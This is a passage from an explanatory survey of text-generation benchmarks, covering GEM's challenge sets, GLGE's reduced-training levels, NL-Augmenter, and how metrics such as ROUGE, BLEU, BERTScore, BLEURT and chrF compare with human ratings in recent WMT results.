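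Quality is also uneven. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* gives this as a reason for filtering the collection, noting that some contributors supplied only the minimum number of examples. Expert selection does not fully solve the problem, since XSum came second in GEM's vote and still needed drastic filtering. The labels in BIG-bench also do not look unusually bad. Agreement averaged 70% over the seven BIG-bench tasks that Ying and colleagues tested, and their overall figure implies about 68% for the two benchmarks from outside BIG-bench.

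The lack of a sampling plan is a harder criticism to answer. BIG-bench accepted the tasks that volunteers submitted and that passed review, whereas a polling company first decides which population it wants to describe and then samples from it. If thirty volunteers send logic puzzles and one sends a dialogue task, logic will count thirty times as much as dialogue in an average over tasks, simply because more people chose to write puzzles. Ye and colleagues caution that tasks from the research community may not match what people use language models for.

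Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) go further in *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, arguing that even a large collection of tasks shows only a tiny part of the "task universe" and can't establish a general ability. They criticize HELM, a broad evaluation assembled from existing tests, but the argument applies equally to BIG-bench. They would rather have experts in a field write the rules a system must follow in a particular job, and then generate fresh tests from those rules. An airline, for instance, would test whether its chatbot promises discounts the airline doesn't offer.

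This is a strong objection to treating BIG-bench's average as a measure of general ability, but a weaker one to the collection itself. The organisers wanted to find unexpected behaviour, and one surprising task can reveal it regardless of the other 203. Voting doesn't solve the sampling problem either, since GLGE's experts did not sample from all writing tasks and GEM's organisers could only balance what their members had proposed.

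Some later projects have kept the open call but limited it to one field. LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, asks contributors to get in touch before they start and reviews each task for legal correctness, according to Hazy Research's *Contributing to LegalBench*. Reviewers who specialize in one field can catch wrong answers more easily than reviewers who must cover subjects as varied as chess, proverbs and cryobiology.

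Terminal-Bench, which tests AI agents that work through a computer's command line, requires a solution and automatic tests with every task, so reviewers can confirm that the task is possible. Terminal-Bench's *Contributing* awards two points for each accepted task, and six points earn co-authorship of a paper. Three accepted tasks are therefore enough, however original or dull they are, so it is up to the reviewers to insist on quality.

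## Building harder tests: challenge sets and reduced training data

Organisers who choose an existing dataset usually keep its test set, which is normally a random sample of the same material as the training data. The GEM and GLGE teams both wanted harder tests. GEM adds new test inputs without changing the training data, while GLGE reduces the training data for the same test inputs.

### What an ordinary test set misses

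A test set that resembles the training data consists mostly of common cases. Suppose 95% of the inputs in a restaurant dataset are routine, and a system averages 95 points on them but only 40 on the rest. Its overall score is about 92. Doubling its score on the unusual inputs would raise the overall score by only two points, so developers who look only at the overall score have little reason to work on those inputs.

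Belinkov and Glass (2018) write in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* that most language datasets are useful for measuring average performance but can miss many features of language. They describe an alternative called a challenge set, an extra test set built to probe one property. Machine translation researchers used such sets in the early 1990s and called them "test suites". The sets then fell out of common use for about two decades, possibly because the field had turned to large-scale statistical evaluation.

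Similar training and test data can also hide shortcuts. *Problems and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Evaluation* (Dong, Sui and colleagues, 2021) describes a classification task in which a system had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The system could often be right by answering "yes" whenever the two sentences shared words. This shortcut worked on the ordinary test set, which had the same quirk as the training data, and researchers found it only when they built sentence pairs designed to make it fail.

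In *Automatic Construction of Evaluation Suites for Natural Language Generation Datasets*, Mille, Dhole and colleagues (2021) keep GEM's original test sets and add challenge sets alongside them. They could instead have divided the data differently, for example by training on short sentences and testing on long ones, but scores on the new test set would not have been comparable with published ones.

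### GEM's three kinds of challenge set

Mille and colleagues built 80 challenge sets, of three kinds:

| Kind | How it is made | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpopulation | Select existing test examples that share a property | 31 | Records with exactly three facts; tables about women |
| Transformation | Alter the inputs of existing test examples | 24 | Typing errors; facts in a different order |
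| Data shift | Take examples from outside the original test set | 25 | News articles about COVID-19 |

The "data shift" label fits only three of those 25 sets, which contain new material (COVID-19 news in English, German and Spanish). The other 22 are random samples of about 500 examples from the training and validation (development) data. They help detect memorisation, because a model that does much better on examples it was trained on than on new ones has probably memorised some of them.

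The total of 80 also depends on what counts as a set. Splitting the table descriptions in ToTTo by table size counts as one set but produces 693 groups. Counting every group separately gives 940, which with 56 metrics makes 52,640 scores for each model. Mille and colleagues admit that nobody has established good practice for interpreting so many scores. Some striking differences will arise by chance, so a pattern that recurs across models or datasets deserves more trust than a single large gap.

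### Comparing altered inputs with their parents

The transformations are mostly small. One adds typing errors at two rates, turning "cheap" into "chesp", for example. Another removes the final full stop. A third translates the English input into German and back, which might change "fantastic" to "great". For data-to-text, others shuffle the order of the facts and, in one dataset, replace the original numbers with random ones.

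To limit the cost of running large models, each transformed set has only about 500 examples. Mille and colleagues compare a model's results on these examples with its results on the original versions, which they call the parent set. Only the input differs between the two sets, so any difference in the results can be attributed to the alteration. Suppose a model averages 56 on the whole test set and 60 on the parent set, which is slightly easier than average. With typing errors added to those 500 examples, its score falls to 54. The errors have lowered the score by six points, but a comparison with the whole test set would show a drop of only two.

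Classification is also easier to test this way, because a tester often knows in advance how an alteration should affect the answer. If a system labels "The soup was good" as positive, it should label "The soup was not good" as negative, and changing "soup" to "stew" should make no difference. Generation has no fixed label to check. If a missing full stop in the input changes a system's output from "Council to close pool" to "Pool will shut as repair bill doubles", the new output may be just as good, even though it is completely different.

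For this reason, Mille and colleagues measure the outputs' overlap with the references and similarity to them in meaning, as well as their length and variety of vocabulary. They also say that none of the transformations changes the expected output, so a good model should score the same before and after. That can't be strictly true of the set with new numbers, where the expected output has to change with the input.

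Translation into German and back may also alter the meaning. The only check rejected results more than 35% longer or shorter than the original, so "The ferry arrives at nine" would pass as a version of "The ferry leaves at nine". Some of the drop on that set may therefore come from flaws in the test.

### The mT5 experiment

To try out the sets, Mille and colleagues fine-tuned four sizes of mT5, a multilingual pretrained model from Google, on each dataset in the experiment. The sizes ranged from 300 million to 3.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

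The clearest results come from WebNLG, where the input is a group of facts such as (Forth Bridge, opened, 1890). The second-smallest model, mT5-base, scored 66.24 on the English validation set but 42.17 on the test set, using BLEU, which measures the word sequences an output shares with the references. Results also fell on inputs with elements missing from the training data, which probably explains much of the drop.

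The validation set also hid the differences between models. All four sizes scored between 65 and 67 on it, and the largest scored lowest. On the test set, scores rose with model size, from 35.14 for the smallest to 49.07 for the largest.

Mille and colleagues expected longer inputs to be harder. These are the results for mT5-base, using BLEURT and BERTScore, two learned metrics of similarity in meaning, alongside BLEU:

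| Facts in the input | WebNLG English, BLEURT | WebNLG English, BLEU | Czech Restaurant, BERTScore | Czech Restaurant, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 47.34 | 0.85 | 5.34 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 42.72 | 0.91 | 21.26 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 40.05 | 0.90 | 20.76 |
| 4 | −0.04 | 40.18 | 0.92 | 18.49 |
| 5 | −0.10 | 41.18 | 0.92 | 23.65 |
| 6 | −0.10 | 41.75 | – | – |
| 7 | −0.14 | 43.24 | – | – |

On WebNLG, BLEURT falls from 0.20 to −0.14 as the number of facts rises from one to seven. BLEU falls until there are three facts, then recovers slightly, and for the smallest model it is higher with seven facts than with one. So even here, the evidence that long inputs are harder depends on the metric.

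In Czech Restaurant there is no such decline, and inputs with a single fact score worst. The validation and test scores are also close together. While building the challenge sets, Mille and colleagues noticed that every restaurant name and address in the Czech test set also appears in the training data, so the test set can show little about how a model handles unfamiliar ones. Input size made little difference in ToTTo or in dialogue, and in sentence simplification only the most complex sentences were a problem. Overlap with the training data often predicted difficulty better.

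Comparisons between languages need similar care. On WebNLG, new content in the input seemed to hurt English results more than Russian ones, but the Russian test data contains almost nothing new, and its "unseen" group depends on a single unseen property.

#### COVID-19 news

The most striking result came from the three sets of pandemic articles, where BERTScore was almost 40% lower than on the ordinary test sets, and other metrics also fell. The summarisation datasets predate the pandemic, so the models learned nothing about it from fine-tuning. Mille and colleagues assume that mT5's pretraining text didn't cover it either, but that text includes web pages from the pandemic's first months, so it probably contains some early coverage.

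But these articles have no parent examples, so the cause of the drop is harder to identify. Gehrmann and colleagues mention that some of them came from sections of the news sites that the original datasets did not cover, so the size of the drop may reflect the change of section as well as the new disease. The new XSum articles may also not have gone through the faithfulness filter, which would leave more unsupported details in their references.

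A set like this also goes out of date. Any current model will have been trained on a great deal of text about COVID-19, so these articles no longer test it on an unfamiliar topic.

#### Tables about people

Some of ToTTo's Wikipedia tables are about people, and Mille and colleagues looked up those people's gender, nationality and ethnicity in Wikidata, a public database. All four models did better on tables about men than on tables about women, and worse on tables about African Americans than on tables about US citizens in general. Scores also varied a lot depending on which continent the people were from.

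The samples are small. Only about 150 test examples had any ethnicity recorded, and 128 of those were about African Americans, of whom 21 were women. There were too few people of any other ethnicity to compare. Only 19 countries had more than ten people in the data, and Kenya was the only African country among them.

Gehrmann and colleagues say that the comparison group of US citizens has the same numbers of men and women, and that they also matched the groups on how closely the tables resembled the training data. This rules out some obvious explanations, but the groups could still differ in other ways. For example, if more of the tables about women were election results and more of those about men were football records, the gap might come from the subject matter. The result is a good reason to investigate further, but it doesn't show that the models treat otherwise identical tables differently.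 A direct test would be to change only the name and pronouns in each table and compare the models' output on the original and changed versions.

#### Typing errors and shuffled facts

Typing errors and shuffled facts lowered scores in every dataset where they were tried, on every performance metric except BLEURT, whose results often differed from the others. Mille and colleagues suggest this is because BLEURT's training included similar alterations.

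The result for shuffled facts is surprising, because a person would write much the same sentence whether the café's price came before or after its location. The models used a larger vocabulary when the facts were shuffled, which Mille and colleagues interpret as a sign that the models were relying more on what they had learned about text in general and less on the input. That is possible, but part of the drop in scores may come from the metrics. If a model mentions the facts in their new order and the reference keeps the old one, the two texts will share fewer word sequences even when both are correct.

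Whether a low score on a challenge set matters depends on the intended use. A low score on text with typing errors matters more for a customer service chatbot, which will receive such text constantly, than for a summariser of edited news articles, which may never receive any. Belinkov and Glass point out that one need not expect a system to do well on specially chosen hard cases, and suggest comparing it with people on the same examples.

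### NL-Augmenter

Many transformations can be reused. For example, code that adds typing errors to English news also works on English dialogue. Mille and colleagues therefore released their code as NL-Augmenter and invited others to extend it. *NL-Augmenter* (Dhole, Gangal and colleagues, 2021) describes the resulting collection of 117 transformations and 23 filters. A filter creates a subpopulation by selecting existing examples with some property, such as a certain length.

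Following BIG-bench's approach, researchers contributed short Python programs to the project, and those whose work passed review became co-authors. Some programs swap names for ones from other cultures, while others imitate the errors of text-scanning software, convert units of measurement, or rearrange sentences to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*. Contributors also labelled their programs, for instance by stating whether each one preserved the text's meaning.

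Dhole and colleagues tested the transformations only on classification. One of the most damaging replaced letters with similar-looking ones, such as "v" for "y". It reduced one model's accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative from 94% to 56%. Oddly, transformations labelled as highly meaning-preserving did more damage on average than those labelled as possibly changing the meaning. The labels are the contributors' own judgement, but the result may be real, since a person can easily read a word with a lookalike letter while a model receives an unfamiliar string of characters.

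Contributors marked 92 entries as suitable for tasks in which a model turns one text into another, so there is plenty of material for testing generation. The classification results are a poor guide to how models would perform on those tests, because generated text can be partly right. For example, a model summarizing a misspelled article could omit one detail and keep the rest.

### GLGE: the same test with less training data

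Liu and colleagues made GLGE harder by reducing the training data. Each task has three levels, which use the same development and test sets. GLGE-Easy uses the full training set, and GLGE-Medium uses a random half of it. GLGE-Hard uses a quarter, chosen so that the training outputs share as few words as possible with the test references.

To choose that quarter, Liu and colleagues gave every training output y a score. They first removed stop words, which are very frequent words such as "the" and "to". If n words remain, the score is:

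Score(y) = (TF(w₁) + TF(w₂) + … + TF(wₙ)) / n

Here TF(w) is the total number of times the word w occurs in the test references. A high score means that the output contains many words the model must produce in the test. GLGE-Hard keeps the 25% of training examples with the lowest scores.

Take a training set of four headlines, with invented word counts:

| Training headline | Occurrences in the test references | Score |
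|---|---|---|
| Police close bridge | police 56, close 30, bridge 10 | 96 / 3 = 32 |
| Council to close pool | council 40, close 30, pool 20 | 90 / 3 = 30 |
| Storm shuts school | storm 12, shuts 6, school 24 | 42 / 3 = 14 |
| Otter returns to lighthouse | otter 0, returns 9, lighthouse 3 | 12 / 3 = 4 |

GLGE-Hard would keep only the otter example, so the model would have to write headlines about police and councils after training on one about wildlife. Liu and colleagues reason that a good model should be able to produce the right words from the input even if those words were rare in its training outputs.

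Since GLGE-Hard differs from GLGE-Medium in both the amount of data and the way it was chosen, Liu and colleagues ran an extra test with a half chosen by the same formula. ProphetNet-large, one of the strongest models they tried, got these average scores over the eight tasks:

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| All of it (Easy) | 36.5 |
| A random half (Medium) | 35.5 |
| A half chosen for rare words | 32.3 |
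| A quarter chosen for rare words (Hard) | 30.5 |

Removing half of the data at random lowers the score by only one point. Selecting the half for rare words instead lowers it by another 3.2 points, and halving that selection lowers it by a further 1.8. The choice of examples therefore accounts for more than half of the total drop.

GLGE-Hard lowers scores much more on short answers than on summaries, a difference the averages don't show. Between the random half and the selected half, ProphetNet-large's score fell from 72.3 to 57.6 on CoQA, a conversational question task whose answers average fewer than three words. That task accounts for more than half of the 3.2-point drop in the average. On CNN/DailyMail summaries, the longest outputs in the benchmark, the model lost less than half a point.

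Making a test harder can also change how models rank. ProphetNet-large scored higher than BART-large on GLGE-Easy (36.5 to 35.8) but lower on GLGE-Hard (30.5 to 31.0).

Dong and colleagues reasonably object that the grading of difficulty is limited, because the harder levels are made simply by cutting the training data. The same article is no harder to summarise at the third level than at the first. The levels measure how well a model learns from scarce or unrepresentative examples, which is useful for anyone who can't afford to collect 200,000 of them. They provide little evidence of whether a trained model can handle a difficult input, which GEM's challenge sets are meant to test.

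GLGE's three levels are the same test for a prompted model, which doesn't use the training set. Results could differ slightly if the tester picked the worked examples in the prompt from the reduced training set. GEM's method still works, because a prompted model has to process the altered input just as any other model does.

### Challenge sets since 2025

Recent projects have therefore focused on the input. *Brittlebench* (2026) presents software that applies a standard list of alterations to any text benchmark in a widely used testing program, so researchers no longer have to build a challenge set for each dataset. Tran (2026) reports in *perturber* that the project found accuracy losses of up to 12%, and that a single alteration reversed the ranking of two models in 63% of cases. These figures are for accuracy, so they don't show how much worse a summary or a story would become.

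Tran's own tool offers 68 alterations and, unlike GEM, tests whether they preserve meaning. A language model compared 313 pairs of original and altered texts. It judged that layout changes always preserved the meaning, but that word changes, such as typing errors and synonyms, did so only 74% of the time. If GEM's alterations are similar, some of the drops that Mille and colleagues attributed to brittle models were reasonable responses to a different input. The language model could be too strict about typing errors, though, since people usually understand text that contains them.

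Tran also shows why an average can mislead. Swapping easily confused words in a set of science questions barely changed several models' accuracy, but it changed around fifty of each model's answers, with about as many going from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Comparing results on the altered and original questions reveals this only if the tester looks at individual examples.

*Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) offers some evidence that unnatural wording does not explain why models do worse on altered text. The paper tests systems that look up documents before writing an answer, using reworded and mistyped questions. The mistyped questions were less predictable to a language model than the originals, as unnatural text would be, but the questions that another model had reworded were more predictable.

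Deliberately making test texts harder can also make them less natural. Leading translation systems get nearly identical scores on standard tests. In *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026) altered English texts to make them harder to translate, and average translation quality fell from 0.93 to 0.82 on an automatic measure. People found the altered texts somewhat less natural, although still reasonably grammatical and plausible.

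*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor to GEM's data-to-text sets, but it changes the facts instead of the spelling. The researchers started with true facts about Czech and Slovak subjects, then made false versions by swapping in other real names, places or dates, and fictional versions with invented ones, as GEM's 2024 shared task had done. Nine openly available models then put the facts into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a minority language of eastern Germany with about 25,000 speakers.

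A model that relies on memorized facts rather than the input should do worse on the false facts. Given a record that dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote the true year, 1620, but such cases were rare. On 912 items that existed in all three versions, average faithfulness on a scale from 1 to 5 was 4.49 for true facts, 4.46 for fictional ones and 4.44 for false ones.

Model size and language mattered much more. The smallest models averaged 4.70 in English and 1.43 in Upper Sorbian, while the largest averaged 4.97 and 4.85. Faithfulness also tended to fall as the number of facts rose, the pattern Mille and colleagues had looked for in 2021 and found only in some datasets.

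Even the small penalty for false facts may come from the judge rather than the models. Kimi K3, the language model that assigned the scores, was more lenient than human raters, particularly when the facts were true. A second judge, which agreed less well with people, put the penalty at 0.18, between three and four times as large. If Kochelka and colleagues had used only that judge, they would have reported a substantial weakness in the models.

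Researchers have also begun to build challenge sets for the models that evaluate generated text. *Exploring the Multilingual NLG Evaluation Abilities of LLM-Based Evaluators* (2025) tests how models rate summaries with six kinds of deliberate alteration, in languages including Bengali, German and Urdu.

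## Scoring text against reference answers

The choice of metric sometimes changed the findings from GEM's challenge sets. On WebNLG, long inputs looked harder under BLEURT but not under BLEU. Like most automatic text metrics, both compare an output with one or more references, but they differ in what they count as a match.

A shorter version of the Harbour Café example shows how. Suppose a restaurant called The Mill sells English food at low prices. A person has written a reference, and two systems have each produced a description:

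| | Text |
|---|---|
| Reference | The Mill serves cheap English food |
| False output | The Mill serves expensive English food |
| Correct output | English food at low prices is available at The Mill |

### Metrics that count shared words

ROUGE, the usual metric for summaries, comes in several versions. ROUGE-1 compares single words and ROUGE-2 compares pairs of neighbouring words. (Researchers call a run of n neighbouring words an n-gram.) Each version combines two fractions:

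- Precision: P = shared n-grams / n-grams in the output
- Recall: R = shared n-grams / n-grams in the reference
- F-score: F = 2PR / (P + R)

The false output scores higher than the correct one on both ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2. It shares five of its six words with the reference, which also has six, so its precision, recall and F are all 5/6, for a ROUGE-1 score of 0.83. It also shares three of its five word pairs, for a ROUGE-2 score of 0.60. The correct output has ten words and shares only four of them: "English", "food", "The" and "Mill". Its precision is 4/10 and its recall is 4/6, for a ROUGE-1 score of 0.50. It shares two of its nine word pairs with the reference, which has five, for a ROUGE-2 score of 0.29.

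ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For the false output, that series is "The Mill serves English food", and the score is again 0.83. The correct output mentions the food before the restaurant, so the longest series has only two words and the score falls to 0.25.

BLEU, from machine translation, uses precision for runs of one to four words:

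BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the precision for n-grams. A repeated word counts as a match only as many times as it occurs in a reference, so "food food food" gets one match if the reference contains "food" once. BP is a brevity penalty, which stops a system from getting a high score by writing very little. For an output of c words and a reference of r words, BP is 1 if c ≥ r and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise.

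Neither description of The Mill shares a run of four words with the reference, so both get a BLEU score of zero. If BLEU counted only single words and pairs, the false output would get √(5/6 × 3/5) = 0.71 and the correct one √(4/10 × 2/9) = 0.30. Zero scores are common for single sentences. BLEU works better on a whole test set, where the software adds up the matches from all the outputs before it calculates each precision.

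METEOR also accepts different forms of a word and synonyms, so "inexpensive" can match "cheap". In its original form, it gives recall much more weight than precision, then reduces the score if the matching words are scattered:

METEOR = 10PR / (R + 9P) × (1 − 0.5 × (chunks / matches)³)

A chunk is an unbroken run of matching words. The false output has five matches in two chunks and scores 0.81, while the correct output has four matches in two chunks and scores 0.59. The gap is smaller than with ROUGE, but METEOR matches synonyms one word at a time, so it does not match "low prices" with "cheap".

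A newer metric, chrF, compares runs of one to six characters instead of words. It averages precision (P) and recall (R) over the six lengths and combines them as 5PR / (4P + R), which again favours recall. Comparing characters is useful in languages where words have many endings. BLEU counts the Czech forms "restaurace" and "restauraci" as different words, although their first nine letters are the same.

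Gehrmann and colleagues include BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR in GEM as traditional baselines and warn that developers can game them. For example, a system can raise its ROUGE score by writing longer outputs. They also planned to score the test submissions with some unannounced metrics, so that nobody could tune a system to the full list.

### What a second reference changes

Another person might describe the restaurant as "You can get English food at low prices at The Mill." ROUGE and METEOR usually compare an output with each reference separately and keep the best score. BLEU counts a match with any reference and uses the reference closest in length for the brevity penalty.

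| Metric | False output, one reference | Correct output, one reference | False output, two references | Correct output, two references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| BLEU, words and pairs only | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| METEOR | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

The correct output scores higher on every metric, but it now ranks first only on ROUGE-2, and by a small margin. An extra reference can raise the score of a good paraphrase, but it can't lower the score of the false output. The metrics penalize that output's one wrong word no more than they would a harmless change of wording.

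### Metrics that compare meaning

BERTScore replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. A pretrained language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a vector, which is a long list of numbers that depends on the word and its context. Words used in similar ways tend to have similar vectors. The software measures the similarity of two vectors by their cosine, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. If the reference has m words r₁ … rₘ and the output has k words o₁ … oₖ, then:

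- Recall: R = (1/m) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(rᵢ, oⱼ)
- Precision: P = (1/k) × Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(rᵢ, oⱼ)

Recall pairs each reference word with the most similar output word, and precision pairs each output word with the most similar reference word. The final score is usually the F-score of the two.

This gives the correct output some credit for "low prices", but the false output may still score very high. "Cheap" and "expensive" occur in the same kinds of sentence, so their vectors can be close. If the five shared words each had a similarity of 0.99 and "expensive" matched "cheap" at 0.85, the false output would score 0.97.

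A BERTScore of 0.9 is also weak evidence that an output is good unless there are other scores to compare it with. In GEM's first results, T5, a pretrained model from Google, got a BLEU score of only 0.02 out of 100 on DART, a data-to-text dataset, and shared no word pairs with the references. Its BERTScore was still 0.901, close to the 0.918 of a system with a BLEU score of 17.0 on XSum.

BLEURT learns from human ratings. A pretrained model reads the reference and the output together and produces one vector v for the pair. A final step turns it into a score:

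BLEURT = w · v + b

Training adjusts the weights w, the constant b and the model itself until the scores are close to the ratings people gave to similar pairs. In principle, BLEURT can learn that changing "cheap" to "expensive" matters more than changing "serves" to "offers". How well it learns this depends on the texts people rated, which were mostly translations. BLEURT's scale has no natural zero, and its scores in GEM's first results range from −1.355 to 0.495.

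GEM includes two other metrics that assess meaning. QuestEval generates questions and checks whether different texts lead to the same answers. It would catch the false output if it generated a question about The Mill's prices. NUBIA combines several measures, including similarity and whether one text follows logically from another.

### Measuring variety without a reference

A chatbot that answers every message with "That sounds nice" may give acceptable replies, but nobody would enjoy talking to it. Diversity measures detect this kind of repetition by looking only at the outputs. GLGE uses one of them, Distinct-n, for its dialogue task:

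Distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

If a system writes "The Mill serves cheap food" and "The Mill serves cheap pizza", six of its ten words are distinct, so Distinct-1 is 0.60. Five of the eight adjacent word pairs are distinct, so Distinct-2 is 0.63.

Distinct-1 is the same as the older type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. It falls as a text gets longer, because common words repeat. Gehrmann and colleagues therefore also report an average over segments of 100 words. An LSTM, an older kind of neural network, used only 139 different words in its restaurant descriptions. Its Distinct-1 was 0.004 over all its outputs, but the segment average was 0.31, or about 31 different words per segment.

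GEM also counts the n-grams that appear only once, and calculates Shannon entropy, which measures how unpredictable the words are:

H = −Σ p(w) × log₂ p(w)

Here p(w) is the fraction of all the words that are w. The LSTM's restaurant descriptions had an entropy of 5.6 bits, equivalent to choosing among about 50 equally common words. One system's XSum summaries had 9.3 bits, equivalent to about 630. Most of that difference comes from the task, since news covers more subjects than restaurant listings.

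Random words would score very well on all these measures of diversity, so the measures are only useful alongside a measure of quality. Gehrmann and colleagues note that diversity and quality often conflict, because a model can produce more varied text by choosing less likely words, but this somewhat reduces the text's quality.

### The same systems in a different order

GEM's first results include four systems fine-tuned on E2E, the restaurant dataset that came top of its members' vote. TGen, unlike the pretrained BART and T5, was designed to generate text from structured input. These are their scores on the validation set:

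| System | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BERTScore | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 46.9 | 75.0 | 50.3 | 58.9 | 0.394 | 0.950 | 0.252 |
| TGen | 46.0 | 74.7 | 49.6 | 58.4 | 0.391 | 0.949 | 0.412 |
| BART | 43.5 | 73.6 | 48.5 | 57.8 | 0.373 | 0.948 | 0.190 |
| T5 | 43.0 | 72.6 | 47.5 | 56.4 | 0.369 | 0.945 | 0.384 |

The first six metrics, including BLEU, all put the LSTM first and T5 last. On BLEURT, TGen is first, T5 is second and well above the LSTM in third, and BART is last. A developer choosing between T5 and the LSTM would therefore reach opposite conclusions from BLEU and BLEURT.

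BERTScore compares meaning, as BLEURT does, but gives the same order as BLEU, so the difference between counting words and comparing meaning doesn't explain this. Six metrics against one is also weaker evidence than it seems, because four of the six count words or word sequences shared with the same references and METEOR does nearly the same, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. BLEURT could also be wrong, especially since restaurant descriptions are very different from the translations it was trained on. The table has no human ratings to show which order is right.

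Metrics other than BLEURT sometimes disagree with each other too. On Czech Restaurant, where the English-only version of BLEURT in GEM's results can't be used, the smallest of four mT5 models got the best BLEU score (17.9) and the largest got the worst (17.0), although ROUGE-1 and BERTScore both rose steadily with model size. On Russian WebNLG, the mBART model came first on ROUGE-1 and a close second on BLEU, but last on BERTScore.

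Many of these gaps are small. The LSTM leads TGen by less than one BLEU point, and the four E2E systems' BERTScores are within 0.005 of each other. A different validation set could easily reverse some of the closer results.

### Agreement on systems and on single outputs

Researchers decide which metrics to trust by comparing metric scores with human ratings. At the system level, they check whether the metric and the raters agree about which system is better over a whole test set. At the segment level, they check agreement about single outputs, which in translation are usually a sentence or a short passage.

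System-level agreement is usually easier because random errors cancel out. If a metric is typically wrong by 20 points on a single output, and the errors are independent, its average over 400 outputs will be wrong by about one point. Averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias, however. If one system paraphrases more than another, word-overlap metrics may underrate it on every output, and a larger test set won't correct this.

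#### Evidence up to 2022

When GEM began, the evidence for metrics based on meaning already varied by task. Gehrmann and colleagues reported that these metrics had greatly improved agreement with human ratings in translation. But they also cited a 2020 comparison of summarisation metrics in which BERTScore did no better than ROUGE. On some tasks, traditional metrics still agreed well with human judgments of systems.

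Scialom and Hill (2021) built *BEAMetrics* to test metrics across several tasks, languages and aspects of quality. The metrics' performance differed greatly between tasks, and was consistently poor where many different answers could be right or where judging an answer required general knowledge. This supports GLGE's decision to leave out open-ended writing.

By 2022, better systems had made the problem more urgent. In *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam reviewed two decades of criticism and argued that the features older metrics measure could often no longer separate neural systems. Counting the words an output shares with a reference is a reasonable way to tell a system that writes broken sentences from one that doesn't, but it is much less useful when both write well and differ only in an occasional wrong fact.

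#### The WMT results of 2025 and 2026

The best recent evidence comes from WMT, the yearly translation conference, which compares dozens of metrics against the same human ratings. The 2025 comparison covered 16 language pairs and used texts chosen for their difficulty. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman et al., 2025) reports that model judges (language models prompted or trained to rate outputs) were the best at identifying the better system.

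On single outputs, however, three older reference-based metrics, chrF, BERTScore and YiSi-1 (which also compares word vectors), ranked highest, above both the model judges and recent metrics trained on human ratings. Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising and say that it needs more analysis. The choice of languages may partly explain it. Some, such as Bhojpuri, have little training data, and metrics that depend on training could be less accurate for them, while chrF needs only a reference.

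The 2026 results no longer showed this advantage. Tencent's Hunyuan team (2026), in *Hy-MT3*, a report on the company's translation models, reproduces the official figures for eight translation directions:

| Evaluator | Type | Uses a reference? | Agreement on systems | Agreement on single outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Model judge | No | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| chrF | Shared characters | Yes | 0.890 | 0.601 |
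| spBLEU | BLEU on pieces of words | Yes | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| GEMBA with Llama 3.3 70B | Model judge | No | 0.884 | 0.510 |
| COMET22 | Trained on human ratings | Yes | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| BERTScore | Similarity of word vectors | Yes | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| xCOMET XXL | Trained on human ratings | Yes | 0.822 | 0.540 |
| COMETKiwi22 | Trained on human ratings | No | 0.724 | 0.426 |

The two columns use different scales. The first is soft pairwise accuracy, which measures how closely a metric matches the human comparison of each pair of systems, accounting for how certain that comparison is. The second is the correlation between differences in the metric's scores and differences in the human ratings. Guessing would give a correlation of about zero but a much higher pairwise accuracy, so the figures are comparable only within a column.

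chrF scores only 0.034 below Gemini, the best official entry, at judging whole systems, but 0.135 below it at judging single outputs. Comparing character sequences is therefore still a fairly good way to choose between translation systems, but a much worse way to identify their bad translations.

Newer methods are not always better than chrF. The judge built on Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, scored below chrF in both columns. So did xCOMET, even though it was trained on human ratings. COMET22 did slightly better than chrF on single outputs and worse on systems.

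The model judges took the lead on single outputs in 2026. The underlying models had improved, but WMT had also changed its measure of agreement. In 2025 it measured how accurately a metric ranked different translations of the same text, allowing for ties. Because both the measure and the languages changed, comparing the two years doesn't show how much any one method improved.

The WMT figures also come from translation, where the input determines most of what a good output says. They are probably too optimistic for summaries, which leave the writer more choice, and they don't support using chrF to score stories.

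### When the reference is the weaker text

All these metrics use similarity to the reference as a measure of quality. When a system writes better than the person who supplied the reference, its improvements can therefore lower its score.

In translation, some systems already rank above human references. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined WMT evaluations in which experts marked errors in both human references and machine translations. A human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three pairs in 2024. For English to German, one reference came sixth and another ninth in a field of 19. Across all three years, 19% to 87% of reference passages had at least one marked error, depending on the language pair. Many of those errors may be minor, but they show that references are not perfect answers.

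Kim and colleagues then deliberately damaged references and scored the same translations against the clean and damaged versions. Swapping names, such as one painter's for another's, could reverse up to eight of the 36 comparisons between nine systems. Puzzlingly, the average chrF score rose by 43 points after the swaps, although changing a name in the reference should normally lower a correct translation's score. The result is a reason to check the names in references, but the size of the effect needs confirmation.

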